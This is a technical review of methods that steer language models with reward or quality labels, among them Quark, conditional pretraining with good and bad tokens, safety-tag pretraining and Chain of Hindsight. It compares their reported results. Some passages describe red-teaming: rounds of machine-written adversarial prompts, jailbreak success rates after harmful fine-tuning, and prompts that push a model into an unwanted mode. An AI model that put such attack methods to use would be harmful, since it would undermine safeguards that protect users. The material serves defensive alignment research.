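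For each test prompt, the model generated 25 continuations. The main measure is the probability that at least one of them is toxic. Fluency is measured by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss of a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on the text. The last column shows the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | At least one toxic in 25 | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
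|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.80 |

DAPT continues pretraining only on non-toxic text, which is a form of filtering. DExperts leaves the model unchanged and adjusts each next-token probability using one model of good text and one of bad text. Both lowered toxicity much less than Quark did and nearly tripled the perplexity.

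The risk varies between prompts, but the reduction is clearly large. If every continuation carried the same risk, the figures would mean about one toxic text in 35 for GPT-2 and one in 700 for Quark. The reduction also carried over to WritingPrompts, a set of story openings not used in training, where the probability fell from 0.610 to 0.018, compared with 0.048 for PPO.

Quark's lead over PPO is less certain. The difference between 0.035 and 0.044 amounts to 90 of the 10,000 prompts, which sampling noise alone would not easily produce. But training runs of the same method can differ, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few to give error bars. They also wrote the PPO baseline themselves.

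The Perspective API both supplied the training reward and scored the results, so the models may have learned its quirks. The team therefore asked people to compare outputs for 100 prompts from each dataset. Raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 per cent of comparisons on RealToxicityPrompts, and more toxic in 7 per cent. Quark and PPO tied there, with each rated less toxic in 12 per cent of comparisons, although Lu and colleagues write that Quark was less toxic than every baseline. Raters preferred Quark's text to PPO's for fluency (28 to 18 per cent) and for staying on topic (22 to 14 per cent). They also found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's on the story openings, by 15 to 8 per cent.

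### Sentiment and repetition

A second experiment trained the model to continue prompts with the opposite sentiment. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, and the model and settings were the same as for toxicity. GPT-2 continued none of the negative test prompts positively. Quark raised the share of positive continuations to 46.55 per cent, PPO to 43.13 and the CTRL baseline, whose control codes come from existing data, to 18.88. On neutral prompts, Quark and PPO reached about 95 per cent. When the goal was negative text, Quark cut the share of positive continuations after positive prompts from 99.08 to 27.50 per cent, and PPO cut it to 32.22. Quark's perplexity was slightly lower than PPO's for both goals.

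Even after sixteen rounds, more than half of the continuations of negative prompts were still negative. The original model very rarely produced positive continuations for these prompts, and only repeated sampling and sorting could make them common.

In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues tried to stop a smaller GPT-2, already fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, from repeating itself. They tested it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, because that is where repetition is worst. For training, they drew half of the samples greedily and half at random so that the pool contained both repetitive and varied text. The reward multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique, and the pool had eight reward levels.

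The comparison included unlikelihood training, which adds a term to the next-token loss to lower the probability of listed unwanted tokens, such as those that repeat earlier text. Quark used diversity as its reward, and people rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

| Training | Diversity | Perplexity on real text | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 24.23 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 26.22 | 2.77 |
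| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 28.57 | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 0.67 | 27.97 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone beat Quark alone, even on the measure that Quark was optimising. This is probably because unlikelihood training marks the exact tokens to avoid, whereas Quark gives a whole passage one label and the network must learn which words led to it. When a developer can penalise a fault token by token in the loss, there is little reason to use a reward token instead. The two methods still worked best together, with raters giving the combination 3.87, close to the 4.07 they gave the real Wikipedia text.

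### What each part contributes

Lu and colleagues changed Quark's parts one at a time in the toxicity experiment to isolate each part's effect. The results below are for validation prompts, and the top row shows the standard method.

| How the model samples during training | Levels it trains on | At least one toxic in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the top token | All | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
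| With a random token | All | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Original model, no token | All | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| With the top token | Top only | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Without tokens | Top only | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

The version in the third row is closest to conditional training on a fixed source of text, because all its samples come from the original model. Its probability of a toxic text is 0.183, about five times as high as with fresh samples from the improving model. Sampling with random tokens reduces toxicity less than sampling with the top token, because four fifths of the samples then come from lower levels and the best level improves more slowly. Perplexity hardly differs between these three versions, so the lower toxicity comes with little loss of fluency.

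Training on the top level alone cut toxicity further, to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the share of distinct word pairs fell by almost half. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the texts in the top level. This is plausible because, with the same number of training steps, the model trains on each of those texts five times as often. The lower levels in the standard method seem to have kept the model's language varied, which is the advantage of labelling over filtering when data are limited.

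The last two rows are harder to reconcile. The probability of toxic text is ten times as high in the run without tokens, but leaving out the token should change little when a model trains only on the top level, because the same token precedes every text and carries no information. The paper does not explain the gap, and the comparison is weak evidence for the value of the tokens.

#### Sampling frequency and number of levels

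Lu and colleagues varied the number of sampling rounds from 1 to 16 while keeping the number of training steps fixed. More rounds gave lower toxicity and more diverse text, while perplexity first fell and then rose. They attribute the fall to the larger pool, which reduces overfitting, and the rise to continued optimization for lower toxicity.

The Quark paper also tested between 2 and 10 reward levels. More levels lowered toxicity, because a narrower top level has a higher average reward, but slightly reduced fluency. In the calculation for the perfect learner, this effect builds up over repeated cycles. After sixteen cycles, the top level would lie 2.8 nats from the original distribution with K = 2, 8.5 with K = 5 and 14.5 with K = 10. A real network with a KL penalty won't move that far, but it follows the same trend.

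Using more levels also leaves fewer examples in each. With K = 10 levels, a tenth of the pool carries the top token, and neighbouring levels may differ by less than the scorer's error. The best number of levels therefore depends on the pool's size and the reward's reliability. Quark uses five levels for toxicity and sentiment and eight for repetition, chosen after a search over K in the toxicity and repetition experiments.

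#### The KL penalty

Raising β brought perplexity down and toxicity slightly up, as one would expect from the mixture formula. At β = 0.3, the highest value in the search, the reference model's share of the mixture is 23 per cent. Removing the penalty altogether had only a modest effect:

| Penalty | At least one toxic in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 13.29 |
| Estimated from the sampled token | 0.038 | 13.86 |
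| Exact | 0.035 | 12.72 |

The estimated penalty did worse than no penalty on both measures, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate. Without repeated runs, such small differences in toxicity may be due to chance. Quark seems to stay fluent mainly because it trains on the model's own text from all reward levels.

### Later tests and extensions

Reward conditioning is still uncommon for language models. *Scaling Multimodal Search and Recommendation with Small Language Models* (2025) uses upside-down reinforcement learning to control what a small model generates, and describes the technique as not widely explored in language model training.

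Lu and colleagues released their trained models. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) rescored the toxicity model with the late-2023 version of Google's Perspective API. The new version lowered the measured probability of a toxic text from 0.035 to 0.018, a larger change than the original difference between Quark and PPO.

ALT replaces Quark's five reward tokens with phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". It reached a toxicity figure of 0.004 at a perplexity of 12.31. Words may help because the model was already trained on them. But ALT was trained on scores from the newer version of the API, which was also used to score the test, while Quark was trained on scores from the older version. The reported 62 per cent reduction in toxicity relative to PPO has a similar flaw, since the PPO figure comes from the older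 version.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues also tried Quark on a harder task, summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences between summaries. They drew 96 summaries per post and sorted them into five reward levels separately for each post, a change they call crucial. They then trained on two summaries from each level. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries from a PPO model.

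| Model | Reward score | Perplexity | Average length | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 2.89 | 1.96 | 31 | |
| PPO | 3.38 | 2.29 | 68 | |
| Quark | 3.52 | 1.82 | 49 | 36% |
| ALT | 3.58 | 2.20 | 46 | 50% |

Quark earned a higher reward than PPO but lost to it when GPT-4 compared their summaries. GPT-4 tends to rate longer texts higher, which would help PPO, but length alone probably doesn't explain the result, because ALT's summaries were even shorter than Quark's and tied with PPO's. Quark's higher reward seems to come partly from features that the reward model scores highly and GPT-4 does not. Quark and ALT used 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO, but they generated and scored 96 summaries per prompt, or about 1.8 million texts.

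Abadal Lloret and colleagues left the KL penalty out of both Quark and ALT in this experiment because they found that it made little difference for summaries. They considered it important in the toxicity experiment, where it was meant to stop the model from writing harmless gibberish. They suggest that one reason for the difference is that the summarization model had already been fine-tuned on its task, whereas the toxicity experiment started from a pretrained model and very short prompts. The ablation by Lu and colleagues, however, shows no collapse into gibberish.

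Lu and colleagues had suggested controlling several rewards at once as a next step. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, using a method called MaRio that gives each text one reward token per quality. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters to explain its reasoning before answering a question. The rewards measured the explanation's plausibility, variety and support for the right answer, as well as whether the model's answer was correct. The model could learn all the tokens from the start or one set after another.

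Adding the tokens in stages raised accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, from 57.64 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to 65.07 per cent. The better of two filtering baselines reached 61.57 per cent. On two other question sets, QuaRel and OpenBookQA, MaRio's best version led the best filtering baseline by less than half a percentage point. The explanations improved more clearly. Human judges who compared MaRio's explanations with the fine-tuned model's preferred MaRio's alone for between 67 and 83 per cent of the questions, depending on the dataset.

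## Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Quark starts from a trained language model and has to remove unwanted habits that the model picked up from web text. Korbak and colleagues tried to prevent those habits by labelling the pretraining text itself, so that almost every sentence carried a good or bad label from the first training step onwards. They compared this method with filtering, three other training objectives, and adding labels only late in training. Their models were small even for 2023, but other groups have since tested parts of the idea on models with billions of parameters.

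### A token before every sentence

The team split each document into segments, using sentences for ordinary text and lines for code. They put a "good" token before each segment whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They trained the model to predict these tokens as well as the text.

CTRL used one control code for a whole training sequence. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked substantially better. This may be because a two-valued label gives a weak training signal, especially when it covers a whole document, which averages about 1,700 tokens in their data. A single label also forces a long forum thread with one insult in it to be classed as good or bad as a whole. If sentences average 25 tokens, a 1,700-token document could have 68 labels, each next to the words it describes.

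The threshold for toxicity was strict. A sentence counted as good only if the classifier gave it a toxicity probability of about 0.00056 or less, and one author later said that only about 5 per cent of sentences passed. Most "bad" sentences were therefore harmless. Asking for "good" moves the distribution of an opening sentence by −log 0.05, or 3.00 nats. But a label that splits the data 5 to 95 has an entropy of only 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split, so the model gains less information from each label on average. For the other two tasks, a segment was good only if the scorer found no fault in it.

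The team left a random 1 per cent of sentences without a token. This slightly improved general ability, measured by similarity to GPT-3, with almost no loss of alignment. They conjecture that ordinary text, which has no such tokens, is unfamiliar input for a model trained only on labelled text.

To generate text, they gave the model a start-of-document marker followed by the good token. If they had done nothing else, the toxicity model would soon have written a bad token, since about 95 per cent of its training sentences began with one. For toxicity and personal information, they therefore set the probability of both tokens to zero, so no sentence after the first had its own token. For code, they blocked only the bad token, so the model could write a good token before each new line. They deleted these tokens afterwards.

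### Three tasks and five objectives

All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and were trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, which is roughly the right amount for a model of this size according to scaling laws.

| Task | Training text | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Probability that a text is toxic, from the classifier Detoxify |
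| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Detected items, such as email addresses and phone numbers, per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million files from GitHub | Violations of the style guide PEP8 per character |

The detector for personal information also counts the names of people, places and organisations, so much of what it flags would do no harm.

Besides conditional training, Korbak and colleagues tried four ways of using the scores:

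- Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out. (In the toxicity runs, by the same author's account, it kept the best quarter of the documents and went through them four times.)
- Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good segments and lowers the probability of every token in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by exp(reward/β).
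- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the reward that the model itself predicts.

They compared all five with plain pretraining. To measure alignment, they drew 4,096 samples from each model, scored them with the same scorers as in training, and averaged the scores. To measure general ability, they estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a 12-billion-parameter Codex model for code, where a smaller divergence is better.

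### Less toxicity at little cost

Samples from the plain model had an average toxicity of 0.0141. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the original score. That is still twice the cut-off for a good sentence, so the model did not follow its label perfectly, although the comparison is inexact because Detoxify scored whole samples rather than single sentences. The score was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered it further.

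On toxicity, conditional training beat the other four methods on both alignment and closeness to GPT-3. On the other two tasks, personal information and Python style, no method beat it on both measures. Filtering gave better Python style but ended up furthest from GPT-3 on both tasks. The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly. In the toxicity runs, reward-weighted regression used β = 1 with rewards between −1 and 0, so even the most toxic sentence possible kept 37 per cent of the weight of a clean one.

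GPT-3 itself came from plain pretraining, so measuring the distance from it favours models trained the same way. The team therefore also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. These are the average scores, each from three runs:

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
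| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

An untrained network of the same size reached 53.4 after fine-tuning, so reward-weighted regression on toxicity lost about three quarters of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training stayed within a point of plain pretraining in both columns, and differences that small may well be noise.

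Conditional training had weaker results on code. On HumanEval, which uses tests to check short programs written by a model, plain pretraining scored clearly higher than most methods that used feedback. Filtering was the only one to close the gap, which it did when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering and both regression methods matched or beat conditional training. The conditional models also used a narrower range of words overall, though their individual samples were about as free of repetition as the plain model's.

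### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues next searched for prompts that would bring out the unwanted behaviour. They started from a pool of known bad prompts and scored each by the average score of 512 responses. They then gave four prompts, drawn mostly from the successful ones, to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, which wrote 20 more. They ran ten rounds of this process in each of ten separate trials per model.

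For toxicity and personal information, conditional training kept the average score up to ten times lower than plain pretraining did, even after the tenth round. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method for toxicity but the least robust for personal information. Every method's scores kept rising from round to round without levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would presumably have raised them further.

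Results on the single most effective prompts are also less favourable than the averages. For toxicity, the worst prompt drew an average score of 0.96 from the plain model and 0.16 from the conditional one. For personal information, the conditional model did worse. A list of five email addresses drew 0.058 detected items per character from it, while the worst prompt for the plain model drew 0.036. The position of the label may partly explain this. The good token came before the prompt in these tests, so the list of addresses directly followed it. The training data should hardly ever contain that combination, and the token and the addresses favour different continuations.

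### Labels from the start or near the end

Developers normally align a model after pretraining. To see whether labels could wait until then, the team took plain models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training and switched to conditional training for the remainder. The personal-information scores were:

| When labels were present | Detected items per character |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 0.0013 |
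| Last half (1.6 billion tokens) | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth (about 0.3 billion tokens) | 0.0023 |

(The text of the paper gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last figure. This is almost certainly a slip, because the same paper describes that run as 300 million tokens in one place and 330 million in another, and 3.3 billion is the length of the entire training run.)

Late labels also gave weaker protection against adversarial prompts. On personal information, the model with labels throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-labelled model had after one. The late runs used 10 and 50 per cent of the pretraining budget, far more than the 0.1 to 1.6 per cent that Korbak and colleagues cite as typical for fine-tuning.

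Their explanation is that learning good behaviour from scratch is easier than unlearning bad behaviour. They cite evidence that language models are slow to forget their training data, and that larger models forget even less. They call this the fresh start hypothesis and concede that they have no strong evidence for it.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of labelling late from the effect of having fewer labels. The last-tenth run had a tenth as much labelled text as the full run, and that alone might account for the gap. Adding the new tokens to a finished vocabulary also made both alignment and general ability worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run.

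### Tags for unsafe text in larger models

To label a whole pretraining corpus, a scorer must read all of it once. Korbak and colleagues consider the compute this takes small relative to pretraining, since the scorer can be much smaller than the model. A developer may not need to label everything. Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, and Korbak and colleagues report that it got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the data. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open pretraining corpus, notes that Google identified toxic text with the Perspective API but did not publish the threshold or the unit of text it scored, and gave too little detail about the control tokens.

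An online essay, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposes using many tags instead of two. Classifiers would tag passages in the training data that show deceit, anger, criminality or power-seeking, and the developer would ban those tags during generation, as Korbak and colleagues did with the bad token. The banned tags could vary with the use, so anger might be allowed in a novelist's assistant but not in a customer-service bot. The program could also record a tag's probability before setting it to zero. A sudden rise in the probability of the "deceit" tag would be a sign that the conversation was pushing the model towards deceit.

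The essay reports no experiment. Its plan depends on classifiers for qualities much vaguer than toxicity, and they would have to distinguish a lie from a report that someone else lied. Otherwise, a model that cannot produce the "deceit" tag could not warn its user about a fraud. The essay also acknowledges that skilled attackers may find inputs that fool the classifier the model has learned, and that the method probably won't extend to systems that invent new kinds of bad behaviour. Banning a tag at generation also leaves the bad mode in the model.

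Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did use a tag's probability in *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and inserted a single tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content", into harmful passages but not safe ones. The tag appeared at random positions that made up 5 per cent of the sequence, which worked better than 3 or 10 per cent. A model that learned this perfectly would give the tag a probability of about 0.05 at each point in an unsafe passage and close to zero elsewhere, so the probability can be used to classify the model's own text as it is generated.

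Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this classifier as follows:

1. Extend each of the current partial answers by several possible next tokens.
2. For each extension, look up the probability that the unsafe tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the extensions with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining extensions, and repeat.

Korbak and colleagues sampled text given a label, whereas Safe Beam Search estimates the probability of the label given the text. Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities, but the search always discards half of the candidates, even if all of them are safe or all are unsafe.

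Maini and colleagues combined the tag with several changes to the training data. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the models had safety training and then harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
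| With examples of refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |
| Full method, including the tag | 8.4% |

The last drop, from 20.0 to 8.4 per cent, is presumably due to both the tag and the search. General benchmark scores were similar to those of a model trained on raw web text.

Filtering made the models less safe, which supports the case for keeping bad text and marking it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar result without tags. They trained models of about a billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic data made the raw model more toxic, but it also made the model's internal representation of toxicity more distinct, so adjusting the activations during generation removed toxicity with less damage to other abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also says that harmful text can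 be useful in training, but it still recommends filtering some material, such as dangerous technical knowledge that a model should not have at all.

Maini and colleagues also repeated the comparison between early and late labels. After the mathematics fine-tuning, about 8 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model with tags in pretraining, and about 30 per cent against a standard model given the tag only during instruction tuning. This agrees with the small-model result, but again the models may differ in more than timing. The late-tag model had standard pretraining, while the 8 per cent matches the figure for the full method, which also includes rewritten texts and refusals. It may therefore be better to compare the 8 per cent with the 20 per cent for a model without tags, which would make the tag's own contribution substantial but smaller than the gap between 8 and 30 per cent suggests.

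### Separating timing from quantity

Two studies from 2026 vary the timing more carefully. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources and interventions fixed and started the interventions after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the models were often most robust when the interventions began 20 to 60 per cent of the way through, after an initial phase on safe text alone. When the decoding method steered towards safe text, starting at the beginning was better. This second case is closer to conditional training, because labels matter only if they are used during generation.

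Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the effects of timing and quantity in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added new text to the pretraining data rather than grading existing text. Another language model wrote short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the documents, judging the content by a written set of values. A special token introduced each reflection, and the same token introduces the assistant's answers after pretraining. One version of the model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in the final stage. The loss covered exactly the same tokens in both.

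The early version followed the written values more closely than the late version, and it chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. Its lead on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The late version resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as well as the early one or better.

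This partly supports the fresh start hypothesis. Starting early can matter even with the same amount of training text, and in this experiment it mattered more in the larger run. But Korbak and colleagues, as well as Maini and colleagues, credited early labels with better resistance to adversarial prompts, and that advantage disappeared here once both versions had trained on the same text. A reflection carries far more information than a two-valued token, so the result may not apply directly to such tokens.

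### Tags for source and quality

Web pages already come with a label that costs nothing, namely their address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document and computed the loss only on the document itself. Their main aim was to make training more efficient. The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks:

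| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Standard, selected documents | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| With domain names | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Standard | 240 billion | 56.7 |

The domain names thus reduced the data needed by a third. The method also helped at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, though the team could run each experiment only once.

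A model that always sees a domain name in training gets worse when the name is missing. With labels on every document, the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 42.7 to 28.8. Korbak and colleagues had eased this problem by leaving 1 per cent of sentences unlabelled. Gao and colleagues solved it by removing the labels for the last 10 per cent of training.

The labels could still steer the model after that. Gao and colleagues repeated the toxicity test from the good-and-bad-token study, using en.wikipedia.org as the prefix instead of the good token, and toxicity fell several-fold relative to a standard model without a prefix. The prefix also reduced toxicity in a model trained without domain names, though by less. On a set of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site as the prefix and 53.6 per cent with that of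 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had been given no rating of either site's quality. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the label mainly serves to group documents from the same source.

Quality scores have had more mixed effects on training speed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares full web addresses with topic labels and with a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, and finds that addresses make the training loss fall faster. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a finely graded quality score sped up training, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Giving the model both the address and the fine score was no better than giving it only one of them. These results give little reason to expect a good-or-bad token to make a model more capable, which fits the flat GLUE scores in the original experiment. *Introspective X Training*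 (2026) uses richer labels, either one of five quality grades in ordinary words or a written critique of the document. Unlike Gao and colleagues, it includes the label in the pretraining loss, so the model also learns to predict the judgement.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses artificial languages in which the researchers control the hidden source of each text. Models that trained with labels became worse at inferring that source from a short passage. The reason becomes clear if we write f for the source and split the ordinary prediction in two:

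p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The sum runs over all possible sources. Without a label, a model has to learn both factors. A label in the input supplies f, so the model gets little training on the second factor. As a result, it does badly when the label is missing and the context is short.

This weakness can be an advantage for controlling a model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever writes the context also controls p(f | context), so a few well-chosen sentences can push a model into the wrong mode. They extend the good and bad tokens to a vocabulary of 844 features of meaning. To label the text, they ran an existing model on each segment and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into separate, often interpretable features. Each label lists some features that the next segment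 contains and some that it lacks.

In this design, a separate encoder processes the labels, which keeps them out of the prompt's text stream. The text model can read the encoder's output but cannot change it. Castillo and colleagues also spliced together segments from different documents during training. This makes the preceding text less useful for predicting what comes next, so the label reduces the loss more and the model relies on it more.

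In a controlled comparison at 400 million parameters, their model was easier to steer and harder to attack than an ordinary model trained with the same recipe. Their 3-billion-parameter model was trained on less than 5 per cent as much text as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model of similar size. Users could steer the two about equally well, but theirs was much better at resisting attempts to undo that steering. The attacks included prompts optimised with access to the model's internals, a harder test than the ten rounds of written prompts in the original study. However, the 844 features describe what a text contains rather than whether it is good, so a developer still has to decide which ones to ask for.

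## Paired answers in Chain of Hindsight

The good and bad tokens in the previous section each describe one piece of text. Chain of Hindsight (CoH) puts two answers to the same question into one training sequence and labels both, so the model has a worse answer in its context while it learns to write a better one. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) proposed CoH in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* to fine-tune pretrained models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. The labels are hindsight prompts because they describe answers that already exist.

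### From a ranked pair to a training sequence

The method starts from the same human comparisons of answers as RLHF. A program puts each pair into a template, for example:

*How would you explain neural networks to a child? Bad: Neural networks are used in finance and medicine. Good: A neural network is like a robot brain that learns from examples.*

Liu and colleagues list 24 label templates, and the program picks one at random for each pair. Some fit any task ("a bad answer is", "a better answer is"), some are for summaries, and some describe the speaker instead of the answer ("you are an unhelpful assistant"). Three templates give the better answer the negative label and the worse answer the positive one, presumably by mistake. The method could also use comments that people write about a particular answer, but Liu and colleagues generated all their labels from the rankings, so even a long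 label indicates only which answer ranked higher.

Most templates come in two versions, one with the worse answer first and one with the better answer first. If the worse answer always came first, the model could learn that the second answer is the good one and ignore the labels. Putting the better answer first also matches how people use the model after training, when a positive label such as "Good" or "A helpful answer" follows the user's question and the model writes its answer with no worse one before it.

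A chain can have more than two answers, or only one. Liu and colleagues describe both the good and bad tokens of Korbak and colleagues and Hindsight Instruction Relabeling as chains of length one. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, the method of *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), rewrites an instruction to fit the answer the model gave.

### Which tokens carry the loss

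Training leaves the labels out of the loss because the model should learn to write answers, not labels. The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of this step, and both remain in the version published at the ICLR conference. In one passage, the loss covers every token that a model generated, which includes both answers. In another, the loss is an average over the last answer only.

| Part of the sequence | Loss on both answers | Loss on the last answer |
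|---|---|---|
| How would you explain neural networks to a child? | No | No |
| Bad: | No | No |
| Neural networks are used in finance and medicine. | Yes | No |
| Good: | No | No |
| A neural network is like a robot brain that learns from examples. | Yes | Yes |

Other descriptions support the middle column. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023) describes the loss as covering the model's output tokens. The documentation for Liu and colleagues' released code describes a variant trained on single answers, which differs from the full method in that it does not predict a sequence of outputs. This implies that the full method predicts both answers.

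The difference matters for the first answer in the sequence. If only the last answer counted, a model trained on pairs alone would get no training in answering straight after the question and a label, which is what users ask it to do. The released code avoids this problem under either reading, because by default it turns each comparison into several sequences: the good answer alone, the bad answer alone, and the two together in each order. The first two are ordinary conditional fine-tuning, so CoH as released is that method with paired sequences added.

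### Copying and forgetting

In the dialogue data that Liu and colleagues used, good and bad answers to the same question often share whole phrases and can be nearly identical, so a model could lower its loss on the second answer by copying from the first. Copying does not help when the user supplies no first answer. During training, Liu and colleagues therefore hide a random 0 to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens, so the model has to predict each next token without the hidden ones.

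Masking makes exact copying only slightly less reliable. Even at the maximum rate of 5 per cent, a run of 20 tokens stays completely visible 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), and a model can often predict a missing word from its neighbours. Most of the first answer also has to stay visible for the model to compare the two answers.

The team also added the ordinary next-token loss on the Pile, a large collection of general text, to keep the model from losing other abilities. The added loss serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty in RLHF or Quark, but it continues pretraining and needs no reference model. The team used it for all the methods in the comparison.

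### What a second answer adds

A label from a comparison has a weaker meaning than a label from a threshold, because "good" only means that the answer beat one other answer. The four answers from the first section show the effect. A to D make up 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the data, and their rewards are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose the developer draws pairs at random, drops those with two identical answers, and labels the answer with the higher reward "good". A model that learned the paired data perfectly would then answer as follows:

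| Text before the new answer | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good", with no earlier answer | 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| A marked "bad", then "good" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| B marked "bad", then "good" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| C marked "bad", then "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The earlier answer acts as a threshold. After a bad B, only C and D can follow, which is the same result that the two-valued label with a cut-off of 0.5 produced in the first section. A developer who has only comparisons can therefore train a model on many thresholds without assigning scores. But when a user asks for "good" with no earlier answer, the first row applies, and its mean reward is 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the threshold label.

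Seeing the other answer also makes the label more informative. If there is a large range of answers with no ties, and people always prefer the better one, a mediocre answer wins about half of its comparisons, so its label alone reveals little about it. On average, the label can lower the loss on a lone answer by only ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, compared with 0.50 nats when the model can see the other answer. Real preferences are noisier, which lowers both numbers, and both are small next to the loss on a whole answer. Still, the paired sequence creates a clearly stronger training incentive to use the label.

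It is less certain that this helps the user, because the stronger signal applies to the second answer and the user normally asks for a first one. What the model learns by comparing answers would have to carry over to first answers through its shared parameters. Liu and colleagues expect it to, because they think a model conditioned on answers and feedback can learn to identify and correct errors. The formula for a perfect learner doesn't predict this transfer.

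The user can also put an earlier answer into the prompt. In one experiment, each model wrote a summary and was then asked twice for a better and more accurate one, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. The CoH model's second and third summaries scored higher than its first on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, while the RLHF model's scores did not improve. The test suits CoH because only the CoH model had seen several answers in a row during its alignment training.

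#### A weak answer can still be "good"

CoH labels the better answer in a pair "good" even if both are poor. *CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the dialogue data in which someone asks how to make an omelette. The preferred reply asks whether the person wants a typical omelette or something completely different, and the rejected one remarks that omelette making involves physical and social activity. A reward model scored them at −0.081 and −1.112, respectively. Neither reply explains how to make an omelette, but CoH would train the model to write the preferred one after "Good".

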